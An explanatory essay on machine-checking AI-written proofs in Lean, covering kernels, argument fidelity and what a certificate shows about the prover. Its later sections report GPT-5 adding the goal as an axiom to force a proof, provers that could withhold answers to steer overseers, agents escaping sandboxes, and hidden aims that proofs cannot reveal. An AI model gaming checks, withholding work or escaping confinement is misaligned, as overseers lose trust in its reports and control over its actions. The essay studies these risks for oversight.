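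Con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof, has a comparison mode that does the same job with separately written code. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it matched all five of Alpöge's main theorems to the challenge. These include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in arithmetic progressions. The challenge file contains 51,692 definitions and theorems, while the full proof contains about 1.47 million. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files the proof uses were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

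### Checking an export instead of live code

The communities ran their final checks on an exported file that lists definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data, so that any malicious program in the source would not reach the checkers. The Lean manual describes the same precaution for comparator.

How the export was produced doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. If a hidden program had replaced Alpöge's proof with another, the kernels would still have had to accept the replacement, and its statement would still have had to match the challenge. Dozens of people compiled the source and got the same export, which shows that the published code contains the proof. That matters to anyone who wants to study the proof, but it adds little evidence that the theorem is true.

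The export also reduces the computing resources needed for checking. Sutherland published the 61.6 GB export with a checksum so others could confirm they had the same file. Anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can check it without compiling the source. Con-leche needs only about 50 GB, a tenth of the memory in the machine Buzzard used for Fermat.

### Which checkers ran

Sutherland's page records the position on the evening of November 20:

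| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | The compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | The export | Accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | The export | Accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
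| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | The export | Declined to judge it, because they did not support one data type in the proof |
| Lean's official kernel | The export | Still running |

By November 22 con-ron had accepted the export too. The communities' statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier found that this run was still unfinished the next morning. By then the kernel had accepted the same proof from the compiled files, so the discrepancy is about which copy it had checked. This matters a little because malicious code can't reach the export.

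*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a later run that largely settled the matter, using comparator in its paranoid mode on a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. All six kernels, including the official one, accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's computer cluster didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox.

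Although the checks used several programs, they were not fully independent. Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A fault common to Claude models could in principle have affected all of these steps. This seems a small worry here, because the official kernel and nanoda don't depend on Claude, and anyone who doubts the reports can download the files and rerun the checks with a few commands. For a result with fewer volunteers to check it, the risk of a shared fault would be a good reason to have a person or a different company's model run the checks.

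### Shortening and explaining the proof

The certificate took a day, but a human explanation is still incomplete. Alpöge wrote in his note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he had padded it as a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's (2026) *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

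Volunteers first tried to shorten the Lean code by deleting everything the main theorem doesn't use. This would have removed only about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the one meant for readers has about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer.

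A rewrite this drastic could have broken the proof. The challenge file stayed the same, so rerunning comparator was enough to check whether it had.

Jay estimated that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on the original's ratio of lines to pages and counting the original as 250,000 pages. Counting it as 60,000 pages gives about 310, and even that is doubtful, because code written to be short fits more mathematics into each line.

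The general plan of the proof is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide linked to the Lean source, divides it into three steps:

1. The hard part is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. For any small ε, the sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout some arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, each running from some Y to Y^(3/2).
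2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would force the sums above such a bound, so there are no zeros to the right of the line.
3. A symmetry of the zeta function turns any nontrivial zero on the left into one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Explaining the first step is much harder. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated November 22, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so a mathematician who relied on the guide alone would have a conditional result. Interest is high, and hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 for a talk connected with Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

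### OpenAI's 722 papers

The Riemann hypothesis received so much attention that volunteers could answer all four questions within days. OpenAI's release of October 2026 was harder to check because it contained hundreds of results, each of which needs its own answers. According to Buzzard, by mid-November nobody had run the tests systematically on many of them, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

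The release contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This fits the view that formal proofs prevent such mistakes, but it is weak evidence. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about 1 time in 6 (0.55³). The evidence is even weaker if the three papers shared one mistake.

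The share of papers with Lean code is sometimes given as 45% and sometimes as 42%, most likely because people have used different rules for deciding when code belongs to a paper. 45% of 722 papers is about 325, and 42% of 719 is about 302, while Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. The total of 719 leaves out the three withdrawn papers, but this doesn't explain the lower share, because removing three papers without code would raise the share slightly, by 0.2 percentage points.

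The number of main theorems the code covers is more important. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem. If the remaining 252 or so each belong to a separate paper, only about 35% of the papers in the release have Lean code for their main result, and somebody still has to check that those Lean statements match the theorems in the papers.

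One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result. OpenAI never said that the code proved the paper's main theorem, and a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that would have been mistaken.

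Comparator can't catch this kind of mismatch by itself. The code for the Lech paper is one of the challenge files in OpenAI's release. A successful run confirms that the proof matches OpenAI's challenge, but it doesn't check whether the challenge matches the paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge used a definition that Mathlib's contributors had written independently of the prover.

The checks on the proofs themselves are much easier to automate. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. One person can do that for the whole release, but answering the first question requires someone who can read each paper.

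### Is certified truth enough?

Many mathematicians accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true but are unhappy with the proof. Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that definition, 17 million lines of uncommented code are not a proof. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value in proofs, but the definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and an overseer who only needs to know that has her answer.

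That answer is useful even without an explanation. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and that a correct proof would remove that assumption whether or not anyone understood it.

Certification can also help people do mathematics that they do understand. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes research papers of more than 100 pages, with five or six parts that must all fit together at the end. He uses AI to check finished parts in Lean so he can take bigger risks with the rest.

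The argument for certification is weaker when nobody doubted the theorem. For this reason, Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's Fermat code probably has little lasting value. They also describe a human team that was already formalising a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written Lean code for it. The team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than throwing it away and starting again with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues think a formalisation of known mathematics is valuable if people can use it to do more mathematics, and that having a bad formalisation is worse than having none.

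Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. Sernau's rewrite may be a first step toward this, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people can follow.

Being readable doesn't make a proof correct either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. That same day, people who had examined it with AI models were writing to Vakil about problems in it, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

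Understanding a proof offers some protection that a certificate lacks. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses proofs that turned out to be flawed but that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust. If all the kernels turned out to have wrongly accepted a step in Alpöge's proof, a corrected kernel would identify the step. But someone, human or AI, would have to understand how the argument worked to decide whether the rest of it could be saved.

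## Whether the formal proof follows the argument written in words

AI companies often publish a hard result twice, as a paper in mathematical prose and as Lean code. The code can settle whether the theorem is true. Readers who also take it as confirmation that the paper's argument is correct are relying on argument fidelity, which means that the formal proof follows the argument in words. Eigner and colleagues define it to include statement fidelity, so the formal proof must also reach the author's theorem. Argument fidelity is a relation between two texts, neither of which has to reflect how the model found its answer internally.

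### Proof irrelevance

Lean's logic has a rule, proof irrelevance, that makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal by definition. One line of Lean demonstrates it:

```
theorem any_two_proofs (p : Prop) (a b : p) : a = b := rfl
```

Here `a` and `b` are any two proofs of `p`, and `rfl` is the proof that a thing equals itself. The kernel accepts the line without comparing the contents of `a` and `b`. This lets a library's contributors replace a long proof with a short one without breaking later theorems, but it also means that acceptance can't show which argument the prover used.

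Removing the rule from Lean's logic wouldn't help someone check a paper. Lean stores the proof term, so anyone can read it and see how it proves the result. But the kernel never receives the paper, so it can't compare the term with the paper's argument.

### A wrong argument and a correct proof

Bastounis and colleagues show the problem with a claim from school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1, which is true. They gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty argument for it and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The argument was that p has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so

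p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1.

Both parts of this are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1, because the factor x − 1 is negative there. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither (x − 1)² nor x + 1 is negative for x ≥ −1. ChatGPT-6 returned a Lean proof with the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. A user checking whether the original argument worked could easily have concluded that it did.

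In their second example, the written argument is correct. Let A be a symmetric real matrix, so the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. The claim is that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is at least 0. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal and shows that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of A's eigenvalues. The Lean proof from ChatGPT-6 leaves A as it is and computes the same trace as the sum of the squares of all A's entries.

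The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are valid, but the written one relies on the theorem that every real symmetric matrix has a basis of eigenvectors. The Lean proof doesn't use that theorem, so checking it doesn't show whether the written proof applied the theorem correctly.

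### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same thing happened in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their smooth solutions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, in finite time. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company's agents found the argument after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours on the Lean formalisation and its verification.

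Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared two estimates in the paper with the closest ones in the code. The first is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F on a torus, a surface on which two coordinates each wrap around like an angle. F has average 0, and N⁻¹F is the function with average 0 whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F:

```
Paper:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
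Lean:    ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The paper's bound controls m derivatives of N⁻¹F using four extra derivatives of F, while the Lean bound uses five. The Lean bound is weaker and doesn't imply the paper's.

The paper's argument for four is short. Leaving out constants, it goes like this:

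1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most |k|^−(m+4).
2. To get N⁻¹F, divide each wave by a number that depends on k. The fixed direction is (√2 − 1, 1), so up to a constant this number is a + b√2 for some whole numbers a and b. Multiplying it by a − b√2 gives a² − 2b², a nonzero whole number. Since a − b√2 is at most about |k|, the divisor is at least about 1/|k|, and the division costs one power of |k|.
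3. Taking m derivatives costs another m powers, which leaves at most |k|^−3.
4. About r waves have a frequency near r, so together they contribute about r × r^−3 = 1/r². The sum of 1/r² over all r is finite, which gives the bound.

The Lean proof also uses one derivative for the division. It then applies an existing result that uses four more to make the sum finite, where the paper uses three. The paper's bound is therefore correct, but the support for it comes from the paper's argument, because the Lean code doesn't prove that bound.

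The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of a certain problem must be the same, the paper bounds an integral that involves the difference between their pressures within a region of size R. The paper's bound uses only B, which measures how much the two velocities differ in that region. The Lean bound also contains A, which measures the gradient of the velocity difference, and the paper's inequality relating A and B can't remove A.

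The methods differ too. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only a special case of that theorem, together with an inequality that bounds a function by its gradient. That inequality is where A comes from. GPT-6 Astra probably chose this route because the special case is much easier to prove in Lean.

### What the mismatch means for the theorem

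A reader can't rely on the code to check the paper's lemmas. This doesn't make the paper or the theorem wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Reed (2026) reports in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift* that Hansen also said the written proof and the Lean proof may both solve the problem.

The kernel has checked that the weaker bound is enough for the rest of the Lean proof, so the theorem doesn't depend on the paper's version of the lemma. Reed calls the mismatch an error in the Lean proof and concludes that mathematicians must read the formal version line by line before they trust the result, but they only need to read the theorem's formal statement and the definitions behind it. Someone who wants to trust the paper has to compare its argument with the Lean proof or referee the paper in the usual way.

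OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes Lemma 8.6. According to Reed, it was unclear in early October whether OpenAI would revise the code. In December, *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reported on HumanLean, a tool that flags mismatches between AI proofs and their formal versions. A test on nine papers found no errors, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Even if one paper in five had an error, there would be about a 13% chance of finding none in nine randomly chosen papers.

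### Why mistakes disappear in translation

The usual way to translate a proof into Lean encourages these changes. A model writes a version, Lean reports what fails, and the model revises until Lean accepts the proof. Nothing in this loop rewards the model for keeping the original reasoning. If the written proof contains a false step, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the loop can succeed only by producing an unfaithful one.

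Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often this happens. They took written proofs of competition and textbook problems, changed one number or symbol in each, and asked seven models to translate them. In one case, they changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and a model still wrote 4 = 2². The five models not designed for translating proofs kept the edit 6.3% of the time on average, and the two specialised models kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. These percentages count only outputs that clearly contained either the edited or the original version.

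When Gui and colleagues instead deleted the justification for a step, the models usually supplied one. On the competition problems, the models filled the gap in 57% to 86% of the identifiable cases. Filling the gap makes the theorem easier to prove but hides that the written proof was incomplete.

Most of the models in this study are small, and the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles without asking the models to preserve errors. Better instructions might help, but they don't solve the problem. *LeanSide* gave its models such an instruction and still had trouble with small mistakes. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a system that lets university students write linear algebra proofs in ordinary language and get feedback based on Lean. In sessions with 23 students, experts compared each step with its formal version:

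| Student's step | Number of steps | Unfaithful formal versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

Most translations were faithful, but the incorrect steps, which most needed checking, were about eleven times as likely as the correct ones to change in translation.

In twelve cases, a student made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express that product, so the statement didn't compile until the revision loop automatically corrected it. It would be better to tell the student that the step makes no sense as written.

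As a safeguard, LeanSide has a model translate each formal step back into words without seeing what the student wrote, so the student can check whether the translation matches what she meant. The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, although none of them knew enough Lean to write a proof. An overseer who can't read Lean could use the same method.

### Making a formal proof follow Euclid

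A stricter approach fixes the structure of the formal proof before anyone tries to complete it. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called Pistis on 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*.

Pistis starts from a written proof and a formal statement of the theorem. It cuts the proof into short segments and writes a formal version of each assertion, with `sorry` in place of its proof. An AI agent then fills in the missing proofs in order, without changing the assertions. Five conditions keep the result close to the text:

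| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, joined in order, make up the whole written proof | Script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes a single assertion, possibly from stated assumptions | Expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The formal version of each assumption and assertion matches the words | Expert |
| Order | The formal assertions come in the same order as in the text | Script |
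| Citation | Any proposition that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's assertion | Script |

A language model can replace the expert but is somewhat less reliable. Lean separately checks that the finished proof is valid and contains no `sorry`.

Proposition 6 of Book I shows what the conditions add. It states that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction:

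1. Suppose AB and AC are unequal. Then one of them is greater; let it be AB.
2. Mark a point D on AB so that DB equals AC. Proposition 3 allows this.
3. Triangles DBC and ACB now have two equal sides, DB = AC and the shared side BC, and the angles between those sides are equal.
4. By Proposition 4, the two triangles are equal. But DBC is only a part of ACB, which is absurd.

Mao and colleagues compare three Lean proofs of this proposition. The shortest places the triangle on its own mirror image and concludes that AB = AC. It is valid, but it never mentions D or derives a contradiction. The second comes from an earlier project, LeanEuclid, and roughly follows Euclid's plan, but it leaves out some of his sentences and lets an automated tactic handle several others at once. The third, from Pistis, has a formal step for each of Euclid's assertions. Lean treats all three proofs as equal because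 of proof irrelevance.

The Pistis version also has to justify "let it be AB". Euclid doesn't explain why it is enough to consider only that case. Swapping the names B and C turns the other case into this one, and the Lean proof has to establish this symmetry. Mathematicians often make this kind of move, and it sometimes hides a mistake because the two cases aren't symmetric.

Reviewers who didn't know which system had produced each proof compared Pistis with LeanEuclid on 30 propositions. They preferred Pistis in 73% of comparisons for how well it represented the textbook proof, and preferred it overall in 62%. The Pistis version of Book I also compiled faster, in about 13 minutes, while the LeanEuclid version took more than seven hours and some of its proofs never finished.

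Pistis also exposed weaknesses in the written proofs. Across the three books, Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps: 33 assumptions that the automated tactics couldn't justify, 17 other missing steps and 2 wrong citations. One of the wrong citations is in Proposition 1 of Book III, where the English edition cites Proposition I.9 for cutting a line in half. I.9 is about cutting an angle in half, and the right reference is I.10. An ordinary search for a Lean proof could use I.10 without revealing the error. Pistis can also refute an argument. It proved in Lean that an angle was not a right angle, contrary to a claim in an AI-written proof of Proposition I.5.

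The five conditions are necessary for argument fidelity but not sufficient, since they don't capture everything the author intended. Complete fidelity isn't possible, because a formal proof must contain steps that the author left out. Euclid is also an unusually favourable subject, because his proofs are short and cite their sources. Pistis could also use System E, a formal system that logicians had designed to model his reasoning, including his use of diagrams.

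The third condition is probably the hardest to extend to modern mathematics, because every sentence of the proof must keep its meaning when it is formalized. LeanSide made errors on only 1.7% of correct steps, but at that rate, if errors are independent, a correct proof of 100 steps would keep its meaning throughout only about 17% of the time.

### Using Lean to find the first wrong step

An overseer with a long written proof may only want to know whether it is correct and, if not, where it first goes wrong. She may not need a complete formal version for that. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this purpose that splits a proof into small inferences, picks out suspicious ones, and has Lean agents try to prove or refute them.

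Splitting a proof into single inferences matters because a strong prover can skip over a mistake. Suppose a proof goes from x > 3 to x² > 10, and then to x² > 8. The first inference is wrong, since 3.1² = 9.61. But x > 3 does imply x² > 8, so a prover that checks only the beginning and the end will succeed. FaithSieve therefore checks each inference separately. It also has a language model score how well each Lean statement matches the words, and it ignores Lean's result if the score is too low.

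Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 AI-written proofs of olympiad problems. An answer counted as exactly right if it named the first wrong step or correctly said that there was none. All four versions below used GPT-5.4:

| Version | Exactly right, out of 350 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the proof, without Lean | 253 |
| Full FaithSieve | 285 |
| FaithSieve without the fidelity check | 248 |
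| FaithSieve without splitting the steps | 213 |

Lean helped only when the system gave it small, faithful statements to check. Without either safeguard, the system did worse than the same model without Lean, probably because it treated proofs of the wrong statements as evidence that its answers were right. On 200 university-level problems, the full system got 84.5% exactly right, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 alone.

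These results provide much less assurance than a kernel gives for a theorem. The full system still misjudged about one olympiad proof in five, and it relies on language models to choose what to check, judge whether the formal statements match the written argument, and combine the evidence. When Lean fails to prove a step, FaithSieve treats the result as inconclusive.

### When the route matters

Knowing that a theorem is true is enough for many purposes, such as removing the Riemann hypothesis from the assumptions of other results. Eigner and colleagues recommend a separate verdict, "PROOF-CHANGED", for a claim that is proved by a different argument from the author's. This verdict is enough for those purposes, but an author who wanted to check her own derivation still doesn't know whether it works.

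A teacher grading a proof or a referee assessing a paper needs argument fidelity, because they have to judge the argument itself. So does anyone who plans to reuse part of it. For example, a mathematician might want to apply Lemma 8.6 to a function whose derivatives she can control only up to order m + 4. She could not use the Lean bound. Reusing the wrong factorisation of the cubic would be worse, because it puts the polynomial's sign change at x = 1 instead of x = −1.

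Bastounis and colleagues also worry that if people accept flawed papers because the accompanying Lean code compiles, the flaws may end up in the training data of future AI systems.

Someone could instead write a new explanation from the Lean proof and set the original paper aside. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone then has to check that the new text matches the code, which is the same problem in reverse. The new explanation may still be better for a reader who doesn't particularly care about the original argument, since she can look up the checked version of any step she doubts.

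Someone who needs only a few lemmas can have them proved separately. She can write the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, with m + 4, as a formal statement and ask a prover to prove exactly that. The prover can use any method, because once she has settled on the statement, she only needs to know that it is true.

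## What a valid proof reveals about the system that found it

An overseer can learn little from a valid proof about the system that found it. This matters if, for example, she will soon rely on that system for work that nobody can check.

### Four provers, one proof

A 2002 American contest problem concerns three consecutive positive whole numbers whose product is 8 times their sum. The task is to find the sum of their squares. If the smallest number is a, then

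a(a + 1)(a + 2) = 8 × 3(a + 1)

so a(a + 2) = 24 and a = 4. The answer is 16 + 25 + 36 = 77.

Suppose four provers submit the same Lean proof of this, character for character. One repeated the proof from its training data. Another tried tactics blindly until something compiled. A third guessed the answer and repaired its code after each error message, and the fourth derived the equation above. The kernel receives the same term each time and accepts it. Because the proofs are identical and only their histories differ, this result doesn't depend on proof irrelevance.

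How each prover found its proof affects how it does on the next problem. If the product is 334,000 times the sum, the derivation is just as short as before, since a(a + 2) = 1,002,000 gives a = 1,000. But the prover that relied on memory has nothing to repeat, and a prover that tests small numbers one by one has a thousand to get through. To find out which prover she has, an overseer must give it new problems and see which ones it solves.

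Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and mechanically confirmed 398 defects, including false statements and vacuously true ones. They showed that such defects can make a prover look better or worse than it is.

Kimina-Prover, a language model trained to write Lean, wrote a Lean proof for the contest problem. The proof shows that a is at most 6, and automatic tactics then eliminate every value except 4. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, call the step a = 4 a lucky guess. Perhaps it was, but Kimina-Prover writes out some reasoning before its proofs and may have solved the equation there, and the proof is valid in either case.

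Some of the finished proofs by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof contain only the right answers, although guessing was part of the design. Four of the problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad required contestants to find an answer before proving it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a separate language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and that AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

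People have only reports of how AI systems found the large results of 2026, and those reports can conflict. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working towards the same result, says that OpenAI's run began after word of his progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had given its coding agent. The kernel's acceptance of the proof is compatible with both accounts.

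### When the written reasoning and the proof disagree

Many provers write out their reasoning as well as a formal proof. The proof can be valid even when the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The proof can also be invalid when the reasoning is faithful.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found cases where a model's reasoning contradicts its accepted proof. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic puzzles in English, each with premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain given those premises. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and try to prove the conclusion or its negation.

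One puzzle mentions "a design by Max". In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 took this to mean a design that Max adored, and it concluded that the answer was "uncertain". It then answered "true" and supplied a Lean proof that compiled. The right answer was "false". The kernel accepted the proof because the conclusion followed from the mistranslated premises.

In another puzzle, the same model wrote that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and then adopted that reading. A person could catch this by reading the model's reasoning, which the kernel does not check. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading, even though nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

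Some systems deliberately produce a formal proof that doesn't follow the written one. For some number theory problems, *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) advises the model to ignore the written proof it was given and check every case in Lean instead.

A failed proof can also contain good reasoning. According to *MathAdv* (2026), many failed Lean proofs start from a reasonable mathematical idea but break down because a step is missing or the model cites a lemma that doesn't exist.

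### What a certificate does for each aim of supervision

Someone supervising a model's steps may want to know whether a particular answer is right, whether the system will behave well on tasks nobody can check, or whether it has a hidden aim. A machine-checked proof helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

It serves the aim of a right answer as well as anything can, provided premises P1 to P4 hold.

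An accepted proof is some evidence of a system's skill on other tasks, but weak evidence of its conduct on them. Kim and colleagues' experiments show how easily conduct can change. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they showed no sign of systematically mistranslating to let a proof go through. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure 40% to 76% of the time rather than force a proof.

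In another version, the model had to settle its translation first and then write the proof without changing the translation. GPT-5 now added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases Kim and colleagues classified, the added axiom was the very conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after earlier attempts had failed. GPT-5 didn't always hide what it had done, and in one case it answered "uncertain" because it recognised that its added axiom was illegitimate. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But the same model behaved differently on the same puzzles just because the work was organised differently, which is a much smaller change than moving from logic puzzles to a task like giving medical advice.

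What a system does when it *can't* find a proof is probably better evidence of its conduct than any proof it submits.

A certificate does even less to rule out a hidden aim. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a valid proof on this estimate:

odds after = odds before × P(valid proof, given a hidden aim) / P(valid proof, given no hidden aim)

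A system with a hidden aim could have good reason to submit valid proofs, since they make people more willing to use it. If systems with and without hidden aims are equally likely to submit valid proofs, a 10% estimate that a particular system has a hidden aim stays at 10%, whether that system submits one proof or a thousand.

### Using a prover without trusting it

Supporters of the method see this independence as its main strength. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that people can validate a proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that wrote it, meaning whether or not the AI's aims match theirs. Nobody has a reliable way to establish a model's aims, so an overseer who had to do that first could not use the model's answers.

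Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) applies the same argument to proofs about programs, with two exceptions. People may have to adapt a proof when the program changes, and a badly built proof can use up the checker's memory. Both exceptions are about the proof itself, so neither requires trust in the prover.

The opposing view is that an untrusted prover still has choices that the kernel doesn't check. If an overseer submits ten questions that the prover could answer, the prover can withhold any of the answers. This allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of response, all containing only valid proofs. The LessWrong post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, because an AI could withhold answers to steer people towards a plan of its own. The prover has more influence if it also chooses which theorems to prove, since it can then direct attention to some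 subjects and away from others.

The supporters are right about each single answer, but a prover can still influence the whole set of answers by withholding proofs, as the critics argue. An overseer can reduce this influence by choosing the questions in advance and giving them to several unrelated systems. If one system repeatedly fails on questions that comparable systems can answer, she has reason to suspect that it is withholding proofs. This works less well for a prover far stronger than the others, because she has nothing to compare it with.

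Neither precaution covers what an AI agent does apart from its answers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had escaped their sandboxes and attacked another company's live systems, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount. A proof from such an agent would be as valid as any other, but it would be no reason to give the agent more freedom.

### Training on the checker's verdict

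Developers also use proof checkers to train provers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For theorem proving, the reward usually depends only on whether the finished proof succeeds, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

AlphaProof learned largely in this way. A language model first translated about one million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement it was given, with a neural network suggesting tactics and a search program trying them. The network learned only from the proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified. Each tactic took one point off the score, which favoured short proofs. If a tactic split the goal into two parts, only the longer part counted, so a proof whose parts needed three and five more tactics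 lost five points for them. The scoring did not depend on why the network suggested a tactic.

In a test on 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem, because it could attempt the problem as stated and Lean would check the proof correctly. Training therefore doesn't require premise P2, but an overseer who wants to use the results needs it.

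Hubert and colleagues write that formal verification provides a foundation for AI agents "whose reasoning process and outputs can be trusted". This is fair for the outputs if the formal statements are faithful to the original problems. It is true of the reasoning process only for the steps in the finished proof, because the proof doesn't include the search that found those steps or what led the network to favor them.

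Lean can also check proof steps separately, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the results for training. This is process supervision of the proof, but it doesn't check the computation that led the model to write each step. More detailed rewards don't always produce better provers. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested three additions to the plain reward for success. The one based on the number of tactics helped slightly. The other two, based on how automated the tactics were and how much each tactic changed the proof state, did slightly worse than the plain reward.

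Liang and colleagues argue that rewarding only success teaches models to avoid deep reasoning. Their main example is an olympiad problem about functions f from integers to integers that satisfy

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b.

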